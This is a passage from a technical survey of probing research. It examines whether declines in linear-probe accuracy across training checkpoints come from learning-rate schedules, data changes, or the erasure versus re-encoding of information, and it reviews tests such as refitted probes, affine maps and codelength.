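$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(w_t + \xi_t) = (1-\eta)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

The gradient pulls the weight towards the minimum while the errors push it away. Eventually the two balance, and the variance $V$ of the weight stops changing:

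$$V = (1-\eta)^2 V + \eta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}.$$

The weight's variance is 0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.01. Training longer at the higher rate would not bring the weight closer to the minimum on average. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 removes about 87% of the excess variance within 100 steps.

Language models show a similar sudden improvement. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a 210-million-parameter model whose loss dropped sharply during the cooldown. They tried several cooldown shapes, and each time the loss curve closely followed the shape of the learning rate.

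*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that the loss also falls smoothly along a straight line from the weights before the cooldown to the weights after it. We would expect this if the model had been moving around a better solution and the lower learning rate let it settle. But real loss surfaces are far more complicated than the one-weight example, and a model also keeps learning during the cooldown.

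### From noisy weights to probe accuracy

In a frozen checkpoint, the errors in the weights are the same for every input. They can still act as noise for the probe, because they mix unrelated features into the representation. Suppose one component of the representation should contain only a property $p$, which is +1 or −1. Because of errors $\delta_i$ in the weights, it also picks up 50 unrelated features $u_i$ of the input:

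$$h = p + \sum_{i=1}^{50} \delta_i u_i.$$

If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and each error has variance $V$, the unwanted part of $h$ has variance about $50V$. The best accuracy from $h$ alone is then about $\Phi(1/\sqrt{50V})$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Weights probed | Variance $V$ of each error | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
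| One checkpoint, rate 0.1 | 0.053 | 73% |
| One checkpoint, rate 0.05 | 0.026 | 81% |
| One checkpoint, rate 0.01 | 0.005 | 98% |
| Average of four checkpoints, rate 0.1 | 0.013 | 89% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 late in training would thus raise accuracy from 73% to 98%, even if the network learned nothing new about $p$. If the developers then raised the rate back to 0.1 for another stage of training, accuracy would return to 73% until the next decay. A series that mixes decayed and undecayed checkpoints can show the same false dip. For example, a checkpoint that finished its cooldown at 1 trillion tokens may give higher accuracy than an undecayed checkpoint from the same run at 1.2 trillion.

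The effect could also be much smaller. If other components of the representation contained the 50 features separately, a linear probe could subtract them from $h$ and reach 100% at any of these rates. We would need experiments to find out how far a real network allows such corrections.

After the warmup, most schedules only lower the learning rate, which reduces noise and raises decoding accuracy late in training. The schedule could therefore hide a real decline in accuracy, but it could create a false one only if the rate rose between two checkpoints.

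### How decay could lower decodability

A lower rate also changes which solutions the network can reach. If the loss in the one-weight example has curvature $a$, the variance becomes

$$V = \frac{\eta}{a\,(2-\eta a)},$$

which grows without limit as $a$ approaches $2/\eta$. A high rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions, where small errors are costly. Once the rate falls, the network can enter these regions and fit patterns that require precise weights. The new patterns may then crowd out older features or make them less useful.

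Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proved that the learning rate can determine the order in which a two-layer network learns two kinds of pattern. A linear classifier can fit the first kind, but the pattern is noisy and takes many examples to learn well. The second kind requires a nonlinear classifier to separate nearly identical directions, but a few examples are enough. About 20% of the training examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% only the nonlinear one and 60% both.

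With a high initial learning rate, the network first learns the linear pattern from the 80% of examples that contain it, and learns the nonlinear pattern only after the rate drops. With a low rate from the start, it quickly learns the nonlinear pattern and then largely ignores the linear one in examples that contain both, so it learns the linear pattern from only 20% of the examples and generalizes worse. Researchers also added a small, easily memorized patch to CIFAR-10 photographs, and a network with a high learning rate likewise ignored the patch until the rate dropped.

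This explains why some features appear late, but not why earlier ones would fade, since in the proof the network with the decaying rate ends up with both patterns. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence closer to a rise and fall. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, cut the learning rate twice, and saved a checkpoint from each of the three stages. They then froze each checkpoint and trained new classifiers on its features for four other datasets.

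| Dataset | Before any cut | After one cut | After two cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.01% | 69.33% | 75.91% |
| General objects | 74.10% | 79.79% | 81.95% |
| Bird species | 58.11% | 63.95% | 66.09% |
| Indoor scenes | 61.34% | 67.54% | 69.78% |
| Sketches | 64.34% | 64.58% | 64.18% |

Accuracy on sketches, the images least like those in ImageNet, rose by 0.24 points and then fell by 0.40. You et al. argue that the patterns a network learns after learning-rate decay are more complex and transfer less well. The gains on the other datasets fit this argument, because they shrank at the second cut relative to the gain on ImageNet. But a fall of 0.40 points is too small to interpret without repeated runs. The later checkpoints had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. When You et al. trained the whole network on the sketches instead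 of freezing it, accuracy rose from 77.80% to 79.92% and then to 80.64%.

### Representations before and after decay

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) shows that learning-rate decay changes how a language model responds to further training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion estimated sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, which both used WSD schedules, sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell.

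Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints and measured the average angle between the directions along which each model's activations varied most before fine-tuning and those along which they varied most afterward. This angle was about the same for all checkpoints from the constant phase but rose sharply for those from the decay phase. A probe fitted before fine-tuning and then frozen might therefore lose more accuracy on the decay-phase checkpoints. The angle doesn't show whether a refitted probe would do any worse, or whether decay changed what a probe can decode from the base model. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not establish that decay causes the rise in sharpness.

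*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models pretrained with stronger weight decay generally have higher linear-probe accuracy at every layer. In AdamW, how much each step shrinks the weights also depends on the learning rate, so a schedule could affect decodability through weight decay as well as through noise.

### When the data change too

Many developers change the training data during the decay phase, often adding more mathematics, code or other text they consider valuable. SmolLM3 was trained this way, so its decay phase combined a lower learning rate with a different mix of text. A probe for a property of program code might improve simply because the model is training on more code, and a probe for something rare in the new data might get worse.

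The error of the truth probes on OLMo-3 7B fell during the second stage of pretraining, when both the data mix and the learning rate changed, so the improvement could come from either change or from the additional training. Extending a model to longer texts can change even more at once. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models on sequences of 4,000 tokens and then on sequences of 32,000, with a new data mixture and, in their main runs, a learning rate that fell to a tenth of its starting value.

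The order of the data within the decay phase also matters, because new data affect the model less if they arrive at the very end. Dremov and colleagues tested their model on text from its own training run. Before the decay phase, it predicted the most recent batches noticeably better than older ones. After the decay phase, this advantage was smaller for the very last batches, because the model was trained on them at a learning rate close to zero.

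An experimenter can separate the effects of the learning rate and the data by continuing training from one checkpoint in four runs, which use either the old or the new data and either a constant or a falling rate. Comparing two runs that differ in only one of these factors shows that factor's effect.

### Training at a constant rate

The simplest control is to repeat the run without learning-rate decay. If the peak disappears, the schedule was at least partly responsible. *Going Further* (2023) demonstrates this with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The study measured transferability, which is how often examples designed for one network also made others fail. Transferability peaked soon after a tenfold cut in the learning rate and then declined.

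When the study moved the learning-rate cut to epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak in transferability moved with it. At a constant learning rate, transferability leveled off without a peak. This is the clearest evidence that a schedule can produce a rise and fall, but transferability is not a probe score, and the networks were image classifiers. The effect of decay on sharpness also seems to vary between settings. In these classifiers, sharpness fell abruptly after each cut and then rose slowly, whereas Rofin and colleagues found that it rose steeply during decay in language models.

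A model trained at a constant learning rate never gets the benefit of a cooldown. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared undecayed models of two sizes with the best decayed ones. The undecayed models' average task scores were 1.7 and 0.8 points lower before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points higher afterwards. A low score at an undecayed checkpoint is therefore not a reliable measure of what the model has learned.

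### Decaying from several checkpoints

A WSD schedule lets experimenters compare models trained for different lengths of time, each after its learning rate has fully decayed. They pick several checkpoints from the constant phase and start a separate cooldown from each. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses cooldowns with about 20% as many steps as the training before them, and multiplies the peak learning rate by $1-\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the fraction of the cooldown completed.

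Branches at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 would have cooldowns of 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. The experimenter would then probe the three endpoints, where the learning rate is zero. If accuracy still peaked at the middle endpoint, differences in the final learning rate could not be the reason. The data mix should stay the same in every branch, and the experimenter should choose the branch points in advance. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation* picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which suits its purpose but would leave gaps in a probe curve.

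The three cooldowns add 140,000 steps to a 400,000-step run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that such cooldowns accounted for roughly 16% of all pretraining computation for the Nemotron 3 Super language model.

### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints imitates learning-rate decay and takes much less compute than a real cooldown. *WSM* (2025) shows that the average reduces the contribution of later updates, as a falling learning rate would. For example, an equal average of four consecutive checkpoints contains all of the first checkpoint, three-quarters of the change from the first to the second, half of the change from the second to the third, and a quarter of the change from the third to the fourth. The match is not exact, because in a real cooldown the smaller updates would also have changed the gradients that followed.

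Qiao and colleagues compared constant learning rates with linear decay in a model with 245 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, across 25 combinations of training lengths. Single checkpoints from constant-rate runs had higher and noisier perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than checkpoints from linear-decay runs trained on the same amount of data. Averaging the last four checkpoints of a constant-rate run removed most of the difference. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a similar gap in benchmark scores, which narrowed once the model's learning rate began to fall.

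*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging weights consistently did worse than a proper decay schedule across a suite of training tasks. Averaging would still be a useful first check on a probe curve. The experimenter has to average the weights, run the sentences through the averaged network and fit a new probe. Averaging the four checkpoints' probe scores would smooth the curve but leave accuracy in the 50-feature example at about 73%, whereas averaging the weights raises it to 89%.

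### Comparing runs at equal loss

Two runs with different schedules make different progress by the same step, so comparing them by step can be misleading. An experimenter can instead plot probe accuracy against loss. If the two curves coincide, the schedule probably affects probe accuracy only through the model's overall progress. If they differ, the schedule influences which features the model uses to reach a given loss.

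Rofin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for fine-tuning, using four models with about 1 billion parameters each. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates had moved further from their original representations and lost more of their general abilities. Larger steps changed the representations more for the same improvement in loss because the change grew roughly in proportion to step size, while the reduction in loss showed diminishing returns. Models with equal loss may also differ in their representations during pretraining.

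### What the controls imply for the known declines

None of these studies fitted probes for the same property to both decayed and undecayed branches of one pretraining run, so the size of the schedule's effect on probe curves in language models is unknown. The existing curves allow only indirect conclusions.

The decline in DINOv3 is the easiest to assess because Siméoni and colleagues kept the learning rate, weight decay and teacher-averaging rate constant after the warmup, so learning-rate decay cannot have caused it. They note a milder decline in the original DINOv2, which used cosine schedules. The falling learning rate may have hidden part of that decline by reducing noise in the training updates, but DINOv2's smaller size and different training data could also explain the difference.

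Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report that the directions used by their probes on the MultiBERTs sometimes changed more while the learning rate was low than while it was high. The schedule therefore doesn't fully determine how fast representations drift, though this is little evidence about probe accuracy. In Pythia and OLMo-2, the early collapse of representations coincided with the learning-rate warmup, so Li and colleagues' measurements don't show whether it came from the rising rate or from ordinary early learning.

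Lexeme accuracy in Pythia and OLMo-2 declined mostly while the learning rate was falling. The resulting drop in noise should have made lexemes easier to decode, not harder. Inflection accuracy rose slightly at the same checkpoints, which also rules out a schedule effect that lowers all probe scores alike. Learning-rate decay could still have shifted the models towards features that depend less on exact words. Probing a constant-rate run of the same length would test this.

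## How to tell erased information from re-encoded information

If a probe's accuracy still falls during training when the learning rate stays constant, the learning rate schedule cannot be the cause. The drop alone doesn't show whether training erased the property or re-encoded it, because either can reduce accuracy by the same amount.

A network might store a bit $b$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as one component of its representation, where a linear probe can read it perfectly. Further training might then replace this component with the pair $(b \oplus c,\ c)$, where $c$ is another fair, independent bit and $b \oplus c$ is 1 if the two bits differ, as in the earlier coin-flip example. Neither new component is correlated with $b$, so logistic regression, the most common linear probe, predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair and does no better than chance. (The best possible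 linear classifier would be right 75% of the time, but minimizing the usual training loss does not produce it.) A nonlinear probe that checks whether the two components differ is always right.

The network erases $b$ only if it also drops $c$. The remaining bit $b \oplus c$ is independent of $b$, so no decoder can use it to predict $b$ better than chance. If another token's vector still contains $c$, the two vectors together determine $b$.

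Noise can cause a different kind of decline, as it did for the shrinking feature in the weight-decay example. Suppose a component's values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each of two equally likely classes. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, a probe that cuts halfway between them is right $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$ of the time, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If training reduces the gap to two standard deviations, accuracy falls to $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$. The property is still present, since guessing would give 50%, but the component's mutual information with the class has fallen from about 0.91 to 0.49 bits. A nonlinear probe on this component would do no better, because the halfway cut is already the best rule. A probe could regain accuracy only if other components let it subtract the noise.

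### Fitting a new probe

The easiest test is to fit a new probe at the later checkpoint. If it does as well as the old probe did on the earlier representations, the property is still linearly decodable and only its direction has changed.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes lose accuracy when a model changes. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, personal data and similar content. Duan then modified the models and tested the frozen probes on them, scoring the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of comparisons after quantization, and in 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. New probes trained on the modified models recovered most of the lost performance.

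Research on continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another, uses the same test. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, define representation forgetting as

$$F = \mathrm{acc}(W_a^*, f_a) - \mathrm{acc}(W_b^*, f_b),$$

where $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the network before and after it learns a later task, and each $W^*$ is the best linear classifier for the old task on that network's representations.

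A newly fitted probe can lose much less accuracy than the network itself. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18's accuracy on its first task fell to zero after it learned other tasks, while the accuracy of a newly fitted probe fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%.

The new probe retained 76% of its accuracy, but some of that accuracy may have been possible before training. If a probe on the untrained network had scored 40%, the later tasks would have removed about 69% of the accuracy that training added. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), a network learned a series of tasks on small photographs. The accuracy of new probes on the fifth task quickly returned to its level from before the network had trained on that task, so none of the gain remained.

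### Searching the other layers

If a new probe fails at one layer, the experimenter can fit probes at every other layer to check whether the information moved. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, probes on the first three of ResNet-18's four blocks kept between 100% and 104% of their earlier accuracy, so almost all the loss occurred in the last block. The first three blocks had encoded the property all along, so the information did not move there from the last block. A gain at one layer alongside a loss at another, as in XLM-R, would be evidence of movement.

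Decoding a property from an earlier layer is weak evidence about the rest of the network. The input contains all the information the network could have about the property, so decoding will usually work at some early layer.

It is also possible to measure how much a single layer discards, without labels. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image classifiers. They sampled small patches of each convolutional layer's input and trained a decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. The score is

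$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}.$$

In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, excluding layers whose filters cover a single position. The strength of a layer's compression predicted its score more consistently than its depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained weights with random ones to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture, and the difference varied between networks.

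Their scores are lower bounds, because larger nonlinear decoders recovered more from layers that compressed their input. The score also gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so a property encoded in a low-variance direction could disappear while $R^2$ stayed close to 1. The experiment covered networks that had finished training, but repeating the measurement at successive checkpoints could show when a layer starts to discard its input.

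### More data and stronger probes

Too few labels can make a decline look larger than it is. Suppose the two normally distributed classes lie along one direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with the same noise in every dimension. A simple linear probe estimates that direction by averaging labelled examples. Its accuracy is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + d/n}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is half the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples.

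| Labelled examples | Four standard deviations apart | Two standard deviations apart | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.7% | 61.8% | 23.9 points |
| 1,000 | 96.3% | 76.0% | 20.3 points |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 14.6 points |
| Unlimited | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 points |

If accuracy at the later checkpoint keeps rising as the experimenter adds labeled examples, the property is present but takes more examples to find. If accuracy levels off below that of the earlier checkpoint, a shortage of labels probably doesn't fully explain the drop. However, a slow rise can be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

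The next step is to train a nonlinear probe. If it succeeds on held-out data where linear probes fail, the information is present, but no flat boundary separates its values, as with $b$ in the pair $(b \oplus c, c)$.

But a strong probe may compute the property itself. For example, with enough labelled sentences, a probe as large as BERT could learn to parse a sentence from all its context-free word vectors, even though the network has done no parsing at layer 0. Its success would show that the vectors preserve the words, not that they represent grammar. An experimenter can check for this by training the same probe on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network. If it does as well there, its success at the later checkpoint is little evidence of what the network computes.

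Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Spiridonov and colleagues describe one camp that prefers the simplest possible probe, so that any success reflects the representation, and another that prefers the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information. Telling erasure from re-encoding requires both kinds, since the evidence for re-encoding is that the powerful probe succeeds and the simple one fails. If the powerful probe also fails, that is weaker evidence for erasure, because the probe may have had too little data or the wrong architecture. The information may also be present in a form that no ordinary probe could decode, as in an encrypted message.

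Codelength counts the bits needed to describe the probe as well as the bits needed to send the labels with its help. Sending 10,000 evenly split labels takes 10,000 bits without a probe. If training has erased the property, no probe can shorten the message. If the network stores $b$ directly, a linear probe reduces the bits for the labels to nearly zero. If it stores the pair $(b \oplus c, c)$, a linear probe saves nothing, while a nonlinear probe saves almost all of the label bits but takes more bits to describe. For the two normally distributed classes, the labels take about 900 bits when the means are four standard deviations apart and 5,100 when they are two apart, plus the bits needed to describe the probe.

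A longer code at the same accuracy therefore suggests that the information was re-encoded in a less convenient form. If accuracy also falls, the information could have been either re-encoded or erased. The result also depends on which probes the experimenter uses. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used only linear probes, to compare the directions for different properties, and they caution that these may miss more complex information.

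### Mapping one checkpoint onto another

Another test checks whether the later representations are a simple transformation of the earlier ones. The experimenter runs the same inputs through both checkpoints and finds the matrix $A$ and constant vector $t$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \left\lVert r_i^{\text{early}} - \left(A\, r_i^{\text{late}} + t\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift the representations but cannot bend them. The experimenter fits the map without labels, so it cannot learn the property from them. The experimenter then applies the old, frozen probe to the mapped vectors.

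An affine map cannot recover more than the best linear probe. If the old probe has weights $v$, its score on a mapped vector is $v^\top(A\, r^{\text{late}} + t)$, which is a linear function of $r^{\text{late}}$. The map can therefore succeed where a new linear probe fails only if the new probe was poorly fitted, for example because it had too few labels. If the map fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form.

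*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports one decline in probe performance that an affine map could repair and one that it could not. After Dingeto fitted probes to a model and kept training it, the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps for all three random seeds. Probes also failed in all six cases where Dingeto applied them to a model trained from a different seed. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored performance in all nine cases, apparently the three drifted probes and the six transfers between seeds. In the three cases analysed further, a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it required a change along 16 to 64 dimensions that also stretched or skewed the space.

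The other decline occurred in small transformers that Dingeto trained on template-based stories, so that he knew the true content of every activation. An added objective pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of itself. The reconstruction omitted some details, so activations lost those details as they came to match it more closely. At every strength of the objective that Dingeto tried, story details became harder to decode, even with new probes, while the model predicted text as well as before.

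Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but the experiment doesn't fully establish this. The new probes were linear, so they could also have failed if the details had survived in a nonlinear form or at a very small scale. Still, the objective directly rewards removing variation, which makes erasure more plausible here than in ordinary training.

Dingeto also made decodability rise and fall in a pretrained language model, Pythia-160M, by adding and later removing a loss that rewarded the model for keeping certain words decodable. One probe was trained to identify which of 64 common words had occurred eight tokens earlier. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps of ordinary training and to 17% after 2,000, compared with 14% in a model that never had the extra loss. Dingeto fitted new probes at every checkpoint, so drift can't explain the fall. Accuracy fell just as fast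 on new text from the original training distribution. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. These results come from single runs, but they show that a property can quickly lose its linear decodability once the objective stops rewarding it.

Affine maps also worked in larger models. In a targeted experiment, Duan's label-free realignment repaired all 111 of the frozen probes that needed it. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that in image networks that learn tasks in sequence, a linear map between checkpoints restored most of the probes' accuracy, but recovery was incomplete for every training method except LwF. A single decline in accuracy can therefore combine a change of direction with a partial loss of information, or with a nonlinear change that the map cannot undo.

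### Retraining the network

An experimenter can also retrain the network briefly and see how fast the property becomes decodable again. If this happens much faster than in a network trained from scratch, the weights have retained something useful. It doesn't show that the representation that failed the earlier tests still contained the property, because retraining can teach the network to compute the property again from the input.

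*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules. Each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, like synonyms. After pretraining, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped using the other half in the text it generated, but it could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and it represented them as equivalent to the remaining rules. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more steps.

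The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$. Under Adam, each update has a size of roughly $\eta$. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the updates are random, they partly cancel and it moves about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Reaching a distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t = \frac{D}{\eta} \quad \text{with a steady push}, \qquad t = \frac{D^2}{\eta^2} \quad \text{with random updates}.$$

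Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change three times as fast and a random one nine times as fast. The disappearance of the deleted rules from the output scaled like a steady change, and the change in representations scaled like a random one. Luo and colleagues conclude that accumulated noise slowly degrades representations the objective no longer protects. Weight decay could speed up this degradation, while a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights prevented it.

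They fitted their linear probe only on text with the remaining rules and tested it on text with deleted rules. A fall in its accuracy therefore means that the network no longer represents the two kinds of rule in the same way. It doesn't establish that the information was erased, because a probe fitted to the deleted rules might still succeed.

They also retrained the fine-tuned model on the full language. When they started soon after the deleted rules had disappeared from its output, the model relearned the upper three levels of rules faster than a new network learned them. When they started much later, it relearned only the top level faster. However, relearning was already slowing while probe accuracy was close to 100%, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely in the output. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a representation has lost the property.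 This experiment used one seed.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model pretrained on English and French text and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. It recovered French almost at once if retraining began before the deterioration, and much more slowly if retraining began later.

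### Fixed random projections

Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint can hide a change in how prominent a property is, because the probe adapts to the change. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, instead project the representations at every checkpoint onto the same 256 random directions and measure how closely the resulting numbers track a property.

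Rotating the whole representation changes individual projections but has little effect on the average over many random directions. One measure based on these projections depends on the property's share of the variance, which falls when other features grow. Fixed projections can therefore detect other features crowding out the property before a fitted probe's accuracy falls, but they cannot show that the property is gone.

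Their experiments tested how well a fixed projection could predict which examples the fully trained network would find difficult. As a network learned to estimate which way surfaces in a photograph faced, the share of the variation in difficulty that the projection could predict rose from 2.8% to 6.4% on average. The association also rose for a network that filled in missing parts of images, but stayed near its starting level for an image classifier. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also fitted linear probes and found that the probes' results could change differently from the projection's during training.

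### Invertible representations and usable properties

The injectivity theorem seems to answer this question for autoregressive transformers, because it implies that training cannot erase any property of the prompt. The theorem covers every position, because each token's vector in such a model is also the last-token vector of the text up to that point. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

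They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at one layer. It runs candidates for the first token through the model until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for the second token, and so on. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

But SIPIT requires the model itself and the vectors for all positions, and it returns text, which someone would still have to parse to find a word's part of speech. An injective network gives each sentence a unique vector, but this doesn't ensure that sentences sharing a property lie on the same side of a boundary, as a linear probe requires.

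Suppose a representation consists of one number between 0 and 1 whose first 40 binary digits record 40 yes-or-no properties. Each combination of properties has its own number, so the map from properties to numbers is invertible. The tenth digit alternates between 0 and 1 across 1,024 intervals, so a linear probe, which can only split the range at one threshold, would decode it barely better than chance. Changing the 40th digit moves the number by about $10^{-12}$. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits and would usually round this difference away.

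*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) measured the distances between models' vectors for different prompts. Llama 3 and Qwen models gave every sampled prompt a different vector, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a few prompts shared a vector, mostly in deeper layers. With longer prompts, the hardest cases moved less for each token that differed. In a small GPT-2 model, the separation between prompts, adjusted for vector size, did not change systematically during training. A property could therefore become harder to decode even if the prompts remained equally distinct.

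Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several models and tested whether a trained decoder could reconstruct 512 tokens of web text from the last token's final-layer vector alone.

| Source of the vector | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 4.7% |
| Transformer trained to predict the next token | 5.0% |
| Transformer trained to reproduce its input | 33.5% |
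| Llama model with 1 billion parameters | 5.3% |

The score for the Llama model rose to 34.8% when the decoder had only 16 tokens to recover. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the decoder had one vector instead of 512 and had to learn the inverse from examples with limited computation. They show that even a substantial decoder can fail to recover information that is present in principle. For autoregressive models, the practical question is therefore how much data, computation and precision a decoder needs to recover the property.

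### What the tests show about the recorded declines

None of the main declines has gone through the whole sequence of tests.

| Decline | Results so far | Tests still open |
|---|---|---|
| Lexemes in Pythia and OLMo-2 | New linear probes became less accurate | Nonlinear probes across training, codelength, affine map |
| Layers near the output of ALBERT and ELECTRA | New linear probes became less accurate | Nonlinear probes, codelength, affine map |
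| Last layer of XLM-R | Lower layers improved | Nonlinear probes on the last layer |
| Smallest Pythia model | Probes on all layers did worse, and codes became longer | Nonlinear probes, affine map |
| Patch features in DINOv3 | Brief retraining restored segmentation | Other layers, nonlinear probes |
| Feature B in *Hidden not Deleted* | Nonlinear information survived | Affine map, retraining |

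The evidence for re-encoding is strongest for feature B, where the networks were small enough to test directly. Grammatical relations remained decodable from XLM-R's lower layers, but the last layer may still have erased them. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem does not cover XLM-R, ALBERT or ELECTRA, because these models are not autoregressive.

It does not cover image models either. Gram anchoring repaired DINOv3's patch features within 10,000 iterations, but it did so using patch similarities from an earlier checkpoint, so the model may have relearned some of what it had lost. When Dai and colleagues retrained whole networks on segmentation, DINO's late checkpoint nearly matched its best one, but MoCo v3's did not.

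For lexemes, the theorem rules out erasure in exact arithmetic, so the decline must come from re-encoding or rounding. Rare words cause most of the probe errors and have few labelled examples, so an affine map would be a useful next test. An experimenter could use unlabelled text to fit a map from the later checkpoint's vectors to an early checkpoint's, then apply the early checkpoint's probe to the mapped vectors. If that probe did better than one trained on the later checkpoint, a shortage of labels would explain part of the decline.
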